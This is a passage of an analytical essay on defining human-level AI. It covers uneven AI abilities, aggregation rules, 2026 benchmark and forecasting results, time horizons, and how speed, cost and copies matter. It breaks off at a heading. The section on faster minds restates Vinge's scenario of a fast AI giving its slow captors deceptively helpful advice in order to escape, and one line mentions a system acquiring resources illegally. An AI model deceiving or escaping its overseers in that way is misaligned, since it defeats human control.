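In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, a short post for AI Impacts, Grace (2015) explained why "human-level" is a misleading name for the machines people have in mind. If an AI's skills develop at different rates, then by the time the slowest one reaches human level, the rest will be far above it. Computers were already much better than people at arithmetic in 2015, so an AI with the full set of human skills would have been superhuman at arithmetic from the start. Grace describes a machine that is at least as good as a human at everything. Most people would call that extremely superhuman, but the name suggests a machine that competes with us on even terms.

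Suppose human level is 100, and an AI scores 400 at mathematics, 90 at forecasting and 25 at running projects, with all three scores doubling every year.

| | Mathematics | Forecasting | Projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 400 | 90 | 25 | 172 |
| In one year | 800 | 180 | 50 | 343 |
| In two years | 1,600 | 360 | 100 | 687 |

This AI is never at human level in both mathematics and project management at the same time. Today it is brilliant at mathematics but can't run a project. In two years it will run projects as well as a person does, but by then it will score 16 times human level at mathematics.

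The date the system becomes human-level depends on how its scores are combined. If its average has to reach 100, it qualified about nine months ago, when its project score was only 15. If it has to reach 100 at most tasks, meaning two of the three, it will qualify in about eight weeks, when its forecasting score reaches 100. If it has to reach 100 at all three, it will qualify in two years. People who agree about every number in the table could therefore disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

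### Average, minimum or most

The average is the easiest rule to satisfy but the hardest to defend. It lets one excellent skill make up for two terrible ones, so a pocket calculator that scored 1,000 at arithmetic and 0 at the other two skills would average 333. The result also depends on the scale. Multiplying the AI's three scores and taking the cube root, another reasonable way to average them, gives 96.5, just below human level, instead of 172.

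One way to fix the first problem is to cap each skill at 100, so that superhuman performance earns nothing extra. The AI's average then drops to 72. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score also caps each domain's contribution, at 10%. But a capped average reaches 100 only when every skill does, so in practice a system's weakest skill determines whether it meets their threshold for AGI.

The minimum is the rule that fits Grace's argument. ARC Prize also uses it, defining AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can. Its great merit is that a system that passes has no hidden gaps. Its weakness is that the slowest skill determines the result, even if hardly anyone cares about that skill. If the AI's project score grew by 25% a year instead of doubling, it would take about six years to reach 100, and by then the mathematics score would be nearly 30,000. The minimum would rate the machine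 as less intelligent than a person for all six years, which would be strange.

OpenAI's charter and Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" both use a "most tasks" rule, but whether an AI meets it depends on what counts as one task. If we split mathematics into algebra, geometry and number theory, each at 400, the AI passes at three tasks out of five and already qualifies. The rule also leaves out how tasks fit together. Suppose a project has ten steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time. If a mistake at any step ruins the project, and mistakes are independent, the AI will finish only about 35% of projects, even though it is good at every step.

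### The profile of AI in 2026

Open problems in mathematics come with a human baseline, because mathematicians have tried and failed to solve them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, includes two results on the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps, in a term that nobody had managed to improve for more than 80 years.

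Within days, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. As AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. It would be a mistake to credit Astra with everything any OpenAI system can do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics in November.

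Astra's benchmark scores look just as uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers work from many industries, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for automating office work. In a post collected by eChai Ventures, Zapier's Wade Foster called the 41.4% the highest score the company had recorded.

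These scores don't show that Astra is superhuman at mathematics or less than half as good as a person at office work, because OpenAI compares Astra only with other AI models and gives no human scores for any of the three tests. A percentage score depends on how hard the test's makers chose to make the test. Astra is already better than experienced office workers if they would get 30% on AutomationBench, but much worse if they would get 95%.

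*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 93.5% of the time, so the result gives almost no reason to think either team is better. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

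Even here, "human level" depends on which humans are compared with which bots. When Wilson ranked the forecasters individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. When all 274 bots formed one team, they trailed the professionals by about 12 points. So a team of the best bots is about level with a team of professionals, but the best professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a similar finding from a different test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, on which the institute announced in July that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters.

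AI is still well below people on paid projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators judge how often the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same job. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index came out. A second professional probably wouldn't match the first every time either, so human level on this test is likely somewhat below 100%, but it is hard to believe it is anywhere near 15.8%.

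Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's latest model, but the newest ones have gaps too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the actual work of the research group Epoch. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capability index.

| Test | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% | None in OpenAI's results |
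| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra: 59.3% | None in OpenAI's results |
| AutomationBench | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% | None in OpenAI's results |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% with the adapter | Median player who finished each level |
| Metaculus contest | Ten best bots: 0.26 points behind | Ten professional forecasters |
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5: 15.8% | A paid professional's work on the same job |
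| Epoch's work tasks | None of six models passed | Epoch's standard for employees |

Only the last four rows compare AI with people. AI is above human level in the first, at human level in the second, and below it in the other two. Together with the open problems, these results are good evidence that Grace was right about the shape of AI progress. But they come from different models, so they aren't the profile of any one system.

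Combining benchmarks into a single index doesn't remove the unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra's lead came from subjects like mathematics, where it set a record of 170. In software engineering, it scored 164 to Fable's 167. An index from the firm Artificial Analysis reverses the overall order, with Astra at 61.2 and Fable 5.1 at 65.7 according to OpenAI's own table. Since the ranking of the two models depends on which index is used, neither index can show precisely when a model has reached human level.

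The gaps can also appear inside one piece of work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It read Auden's published scholarship, annotated the poems with his comments and built a website covering 35 major works. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint, but identified none of them on its own. This was one user's test, with no human team for comparison, and Mollick admits that vague instructions may have caused some of the trouble. It is also hard to say whether a count of tasks should record this as a success at research and a failure at taste, or as one task done fairly well.

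### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

The claims that followed Astra's release are a good test of whether definitions of AGI can settle a real case. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on September 3 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). Elsewhere he was more tentative, saying that people may look back and decide AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, made his own announcement a few days later.

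Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two Australian researchers. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident there were "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim by.

Brockman emphasized that Astra could get through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed, while Walsh looked for what it does worst. Both can be right about a system with uneven abilities, so their disagreement is really about how many human abilities AGI requires. A single failure that any child would avoid is enough to refute Brockman if AGI requires every human ability, but it hardly matters if AGI requires only most of them. Walsh didn't name such a failure, so he was predicting that one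 exists, which is plausible given how many things an eight-year-old can do.

Some definitions do settle the case, but they give opposite answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. Astra easily meets their standard, but so did models that could barely write a coherent page. On present evidence, Astra doesn't meet ARC Prize's standard, which requires every human skill. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't settle the case, because it assigns a score without setting a passing mark.

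OpenAI's charter is the most interesting case because the definition is the company's own. Johnson objects that "economically valuable" contains a value judgment, since what counts depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She has a point about whether this is a good definition of *intelligence*, but a definition that rests on a value judgment can still be testable. We can find out whether a system outperforms people at most of the work they are currently paid to do, even if we disagree with how society values that work.

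OpenAI's GDPval test serves roughly this purpose, but the company reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). This doesn't show that Astra would have done badly, but the launch lacked the most relevant evidence. The work tests with human comparisons point the other way, though their published results are for other models. On the evidence so far, Astra hasn't met the charter's definition, mostly because data is missing rather than because a word in it is vague.

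More data wouldn't settle the argument completely, because people disagree about which work to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it despite being weak at software engineering. This selection makes sense for tracking frontier models, but the benchmark is a poor guide to "most economically valuable work", because a model could lead in every field it covers and still be useless to a large part of the economy.

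Mollick tried to avoid these disputes by choosing a definition in advance. He counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This is narrower than the charter's definition because it leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and he concedes that it excludes most actual jobs. Few definitions would be more favorable to language models. After testing Fable 5.2, a newer model than the one Brockman and Huang had praised, he concluded that it was "almost" AGI. In one test, he asked it to launch a business that would make $20,000 a year. It produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether it could run the company.

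### Do AI abilities share a general factor?

Grace assumed that an AI's skills develop independently, but they may not. If AI abilities shared a general factor, like the *g* of human intelligence tests, one might expect them all to reach human level at about the same time.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor by treating AI models as the test-takers. He gathered the published scores of 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers 19 models and five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The single weighted score that best captures the differences between these models accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40% to 60% for human test scores.

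Part of the correlation between test scores comes from progress over time. Later models were generally better than earlier ones across the tests, which would make scores rise together even if the abilities were unrelated. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor still accounted for 77% of the variance. That is strong evidence that models released at about the same time also differ in overall ability. The cause need not be a single underlying capacity, because the models learned from overlapping text and their developers were trying to raise all of these scores at once.

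The "fall" in the title is much less certain. On four of the benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that AI is splitting into different kinds of specialist. But the 92% figure comes from eight models and the 64% figure from only four, which he acknowledges are too few to confirm a split. Many of the later models were also close to the maximum score on the easier tests. When all the models score over 90%, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, which weakens the correlations even if the models aren't specializing.

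Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as a sign of hidden specialization. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. The factor weights the five tests almost equally, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's average, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and he found −0.24. Some individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (+0.59), while graduate science and grade-school mathematics were negatively correlated (−0.80).

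Even if the general factor is real and permanent, it wouldn't produce a machine equal to a human. In the invented example, all three skills double every year, so they are perfectly correlated and one factor accounts for 100% of the variation over time. Yet the mathematics score is always 16 times the project score. A general factor means that abilities rise together, but they can still be at very different levels relative to people. Grace's conclusion therefore holds without her assumption of independence, provided AI starts out much better at some human skills than at others, as it obviously did with arithmetic.

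### A target that blurs up close

The term AGI is easier to defend than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested when he called it a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports. A target can be useful from a distance and become vague as we approach it. A driver 500 miles from Chicago can follow signs to the city without knowing where its suburbs end. She will have trouble deciding whether she has arrived only once she is among the suburbs, and by then she no longer needs the signs.

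The invented AI works the same way. Seven years before the start of the table, it would have scored about 3, 0.7 and 0.2, which is below human level by any of the three rules. A forecaster who knew the growth rate would have put human level between six and nine years away, which is a good enough answer for someone deciding whether to start working on AI safety. The same three-year disagreement is a bigger problem today because the range now includes the present, so the rules disagree about whether the AI has already reached human level.

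This is a good defense of the people who used the term when AI was far below human level at nearly everything. It doesn't help anyone who wants to use the term for a yes-or-no verdict on Astra or Fable, and the vague period may not be short. That period lasts from when AI meets the most generous rule until it meets the strictest one. In the example, it lasts just under three years. If the project score grew at only 25% a year from now on, it would last about seven.

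## How should speed, cost and number of copies count?

Speed, cost and the number of copies strongly affect what AI does to the world, but they are best stated as separate conditions alongside a definition of general intelligence. Suppose an AI can do everything a good engineer can, at a thousand times the price. It would be a scientific landmark, but engineers would keep their jobs. If the price then fell to a dollar an hour, those jobs would be at risk, even though the AI's intelligence had not changed.

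### Resources inside the definition

Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence shouldn't include resource limits, which would be superfluous if every machine has them anyway and wrong if some machines don't. They think it would be odd to deny that a machine was intelligent if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer and built the machine with it. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

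Goertzel's later definition mentions limited resources, and Kurzweil's has a similar clause that explicitly includes time. The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but neither definition has to be read as requiring that kind of division. Both can be read as setting a limit on resources, just as a two-hour exam limits time without giving extra marks for finishing early.

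Legg and Hutter say a key goal of AI research is to get the most intelligence out of each unit of computation. Their measure already gives higher scores to agents that learn from few observations, but it ignores how long an agent takes to respond, because the environment waits for as long as the agent needs. An agent that spent a century on each guess in the coin game would score as well as one that made the same guesses immediately.

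In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to fix this with an "anytime test", meant to work for any system, whether it acts in nanoseconds or takes days over each move. The examiner gives the agent a fixed amount of real time in each environment, instead of a fixed number of turns. The first environments are very simple, and the agent gets very little time in each. The next environment is more complex if the agent does well and simpler if it does badly, and the time allowed increases as the test goes on. The examiner can stop at any moment and estimate the agent's intelligence, and the estimate becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

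An agent that needs a minute per move can do nothing in a ten-second stretch but can show its ability in an hour-long one. A fast agent can show its ability much sooner. Acting quickly isn't enough, because the score is based on the average reward, and an agent acting at random averages zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also had to adjust the average so that an agent couldn't keep a high score by stopping after a few good rewards.

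A drawback of this design is that one score mixes speed with ability. An agent with a low score after an hour might lack ability or just be slow. That difference doesn't matter to someone choosing a self-driving car, but it does to someone asking whether a machine could eventually prove a theorem.

### Faster minds and more minds

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished speed from other kinds of superiority in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He called a mind like ours running much faster "weak superhumanity", and a mind that is better in some way besides speed "strong superhumanity". To show that speed has limits, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

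Vinge thought that weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined a man locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than he does. While a captor thinks for one minute, the prisoner has almost two years to work on advice that sounds helpful but will also set him free.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A human mind running 10,000 times faster could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To such a mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to fall. Bostrom also defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many very general domains.

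Ngo points out that transistors pass signals about four million times more quickly than neurons. At that rate, a year of human thinking would take about eight seconds. The ratio shows that the speed of neurons isn't a physical limit on thought, but how fast a particular machine thinks also depends on how many signals have to follow one another before it reaches a conclusion. If a computer needed a chain of four million signals wherever a brain needs one, the two would think at the same speed.

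Today's language models have a long chain of this kind because they produce text one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole network. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces roughly 75 English words in that time, about 30 times as many as a person speaks. That is a big advantage, but far less than four million.

The speed advantage on whole tasks appears to be smaller still. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the evaluation nonprofit updates as it tests new systems, describes AI agents as "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, where a person would write a bit, test it and look something up. METR gives no exact figure because the time depends heavily on which company's computers run the model.

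When people and AI work together, the gains are also modest. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up an AI training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared one model with another, so people working without AI might have been much further behind.

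Machines differ from people most in how easily they can be copied. Raising and educating an engineer takes about two decades, while copying a trained model takes very little time. Training also uses far more computing power than running one copy, as Ngo notes, so a developer with enough computing power to train a system probably has enough to run a great many copies. He expects any superintelligence to be, by default, a large group of such copies.

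Copies can work on many tasks at once, but this only helps with a single hard task if they can divide it up. They also share the same weaknesses. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw in a design. If ten reviewers each had an independent 30% chance, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if the model misses the flaw because of something it never learned, its copies will miss it too, so the chance that all ten miss it is still 30%. A thousand copies of one engineer are therefore less useful than a thousand different engineers on any problem that benefits from a second opinion.

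### Human level at any cost

AI Impacts asks whether an AI that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level". People use the term both for a machine that can do what a human does at any cost and speed, and for one that could replace a human because it is just as cheap. Grace says the first could plausibly arrive years before the second and would be much less exciting economically, yet people often imagine the two arriving together.

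How long the gap lasts depends on how quickly the price falls. If a human worker costs $100,000 a year, the ten-billion-dollar machine is 100,000 times too expensive. It would become competitive after five years if its price fell tenfold every year, or after about 17 if its price halved every year. AI Impacts thought the gap might be short, because few AI applications at the time cost more than ten times as much as a human. But it warned that an early system could be slow as well as expensive, which would lengthen the gap.

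Each meaning suits different questions. Human level at human cost matters for unemployment, for very fast economic growth, and for whether a law-abiding AI project could speed up its own research by hiring machines. Human level at any cost matters for how the public will react, and for whether such a system might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. A government worried about a single dangerous system therefore can't dismiss the risk just because the system is too expensive to replace office workers.

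Cost per hour is also a poor guide to cost per finished task. Say a job takes a person eight hours at $100 an hour, or $800. An AI agent attempts it for $50 and succeeds half the time, and a person at the same hourly rate spends two hours checking each attempt. Each attempt then costs $250, and each success costs $500 on average, so the agent is cheaper. If checking takes five hours, each success costs $1,100, and the company would do better to keep the human, even though the agent's ability and price are the same.

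What AI companies spend on agents can be a poor guide to how useful the agents are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and that the heaviest users among its researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million, well above an ordinary engineer's salary. One researcher may be directing many agents, so this isn't necessarily the cost of replacing one engineer. But the spending shows that at least one company finds agents worth a great deal of money even though they still fail at more than half of such tasks.

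### Giving the humans a time limit

Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) replaces the single threshold of AGI with a scale based on time. To count as a "t-AGI", a system has to do better at most cognitive tasks than the majority of human experts would if they had time t for each one. A one-second AGI has to beat experts at tasks such as recognizing objects and answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing patients. For a one-month AGI, the tasks also include founding a startup and making scientific discoveries.

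The time limit applies only to the humans. A machine could still be a one-hour AGI if it took a week to finish a one-hour exam or needed a warehouse full of computers. Ngo suggests that a principled version might specify what fraction of the world's computing power the system may use. He left this out because he expected the main obstacle to be getting a machine to do a task at all, and thought that a machine that could do it would almost always need only a negligible fraction of that power.

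He had several reasons to expect longer tasks to be harder for AI. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for humans. The longer a language model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can't gather as many examples.

The definition can be extended to groups of humans. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together for time t. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which could outdo the whole of humanity working together for a year. This puts speed, number of copies and quality of thought on one scale, because it doesn't matter how the machine wins. Nobody could run the test against all of humanity, and even at smaller scales the result would depend on how well the group of humans was organized.

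The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a person's one-second answer may rest on months of learning. He had helped to design an unusual new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. After a month or two of working on it, he understood the device well enough to list immediately the consequences of using a less powerful laser. No AI of 2023 could have answered as well, however long it ran, because nothing similar was on the internet. A one-second comparison would miss the ability that mattered, which was learning to understand the new device over those months.

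Ngo replied that spending a month on original lidar research is a one-month task, so his scale already covers it. Asking only about the device that one expert has been studying would be unfair, because it would test knowledge that only the expert had the chance to learn. Byrnes suggested letting the expert choose a question that no AI could answer. Ngo pointed out that an AI could also choose a question that no human could answer in one second.

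Ngo's reply works as a defense of the definition, because Byrnes's example falls in the right place on the scale if we count the learning as part of the task. But it also shows that the time a question takes depends on what the person already knows as well as on the question, since one that takes an expert one second may take a newcomer two months. Anyone who uses the scale therefore has to specify what the humans know at the start. Byrnes proposed limiting their knowledge to things that appear many times on the internet.

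They also disagreed about how much month-long tasks have in common. Byrnes thought that AI might soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, but that a month of original lidar research would be "forever beyond" language models without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all such tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together than people would guess without his scale. Another reader noted that becoming a surgeon takes a human far longer than a year, which is a problem for Ngo's claim that a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything.

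### Time horizons

METR's time horizon turns a similar idea into a measurement. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and the AI may well finish in 20 minutes.

METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It asks them to work as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR sets the task's length as the average time of the successful attempts, and for some it relies on experts' estimates. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance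 is 50%.

The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR found a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of LessWrong posts, gives the 80% horizon from the same evaluation as 25 minutes. Those two points make b about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 26% of eight-hour tasks, and that it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately. Still, the calculation shows how much what AI can do depends on the success rate required.

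Reliability also varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies, or trying again, would help only with the mixed third.

Horizons have grown very quickly since then. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the test's tasks were hard enough. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates using a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that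 take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Ngo roughly guessed in 2023 that AI would need six or seven years before it could stay coherent over several days. On software tasks, it took about three and a half. But his scale requires success at *most* cognitive tasks, and METR's tests cover a small part of them. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Faisal writes that when METR asked models to design evaluations its staff could use, it judged none of the results good enough.

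ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single horizon. Most of the human times in the November tests are estimates, so a claim about "a working week" is less certain than it sounds.

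Equal multiples of human time don't increase difficulty equally for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to half an hour is therefore much easier for an AI than going from half an hour to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

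A larger dispute is whether METR's trend holds for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. METR's test doesn't cover every new model, so he estimated horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index. For the best models of September 2026, he estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. But on tasks that employees assigned, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. For the models used for those tasks, the estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer.

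METR would expect some gap. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and it compares its human testers to new hires who don't know the project, while real assignments often depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. The 80% figure is also very sensitive to impossible requests, and Naam himself lists this objection. If one in five tasks that employees hand over can't be done as stated, no agent can succeed on more than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon will be close to zero however capable it is. Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can take over, but weaker evidence that the abilities behind the benchmark aren't improving.

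### Milestones that depend on a company's choice

A time horizon leaves out price and the AI's own speed, so some forecasters have looked for milestones that include them. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, defined one called the "superhuman coder." A company reaches it once it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. If coordination problems are ignored, the agents would do the work of 900 engineers as fast as its best for every human engineer on staff.

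The project's current definitions depend on what a company would choose. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI.

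Speed, cost and copies no longer appear as numbers, but a company would have to weigh all three. An AI with slightly worse ideas than the best researchers might qualify because the company could run 10,000 copies. One with better ideas might fail if each idea took a month and cost a million dollars. Combining the factors this way is sensible for judging who will do AI research, but it would be a strange measure of intelligence, because the same model could stop qualifying if the price of computer chips doubled. It is also hard to test, since a company is unlikely to fire its researchers just to make the comparison.

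These choices are difficult to translate into time horizons. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but in April he cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to the milestone, and they preferred to estimate how much AI was speeding up software engineers. That seems right, because a company can't judge from a horizon whether an agent is worth its price.

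Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the highest of the project's three milestones, refers to AIs that are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. An expensive system could meet the first description but not the second. For example, a machine that beat every expert but cost ten billion dollars a year would automate very few jobs.

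OpenAI chose a milestone closer to METR's. In September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). That definition includes how long tasks would take a human, but not the machine's speed or price.

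### A thousand copies at fifty times the speed

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI that matches a good researcher and thinks 50 times as fast. Together they do 50,000 person-years of thinking every year. Research involves more than thinking, so they won't necessarily finish 50,000 person-years of research in that time.

A project might take one person ten years, with eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for something that can't go any faster, such as plants growing or patients recovering. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the speedup for such a project. If a share f of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times as fast. Here f is 0.2, so if the thinking goes 50 times as fast, the whole project goes 1/0.216, or about 4.6, times as fast.

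| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | Total | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 years | 2 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 5 times human | 1.6 years | 2 years | 3.6 years | 2.8 |
| 50 times human | 58 days | 2 years | 2.16 years | 4.6 |
| 50,000 times human | 1.4 hours | 2 years | 2 years | 5.0 |

The last row shows what would happen if all 1,000 copies divided the project's thinking perfectly. The other 999 copies would save less than two months. No number of copies, at any speed, could make this project go more than five times as fast.

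The copies are far more useful if there are many projects to do. Each project needs eight person-years of thinking, so 50,000 person-years are enough for 6,250 projects a year, provided the copies can work on other projects while they wait for experiments and there is enough laboratory space to run them all. A patient waiting for one particular cure would get it about five times sooner, while a drug company with thousands of possible treatments to investigate would see a much larger change.

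AI research also involves waiting, because experiments take computer time. OpenAI says the overall pace of research probably won't grow as fast as its agents' output. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, and they stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the ten-year project, the thinking would have to go about 2.1 times as fast for the whole project to go 1.7 times as fast.

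The two years of waiting may shrink, because a researcher with 50 times as long to think can plan each experiment more carefully and might work out its result from existing data without running it. How much time this saves depends more on the quality of the researcher's ideas than on the speed of their thinking.

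## How can ability above human level be compared?

Comparisons with people stop being informative soon after a machine beats the best of them every time. We can then compare machines with one another, test them on tasks whose difficulty doesn't depend on who can do them, or measure how close they come to the best possible performance. Each approach leaves out something people want to know, and in many kinds of work someone still has to decide which of two answers is better when both are beyond the judge's own ability.

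### Better, and not only faster

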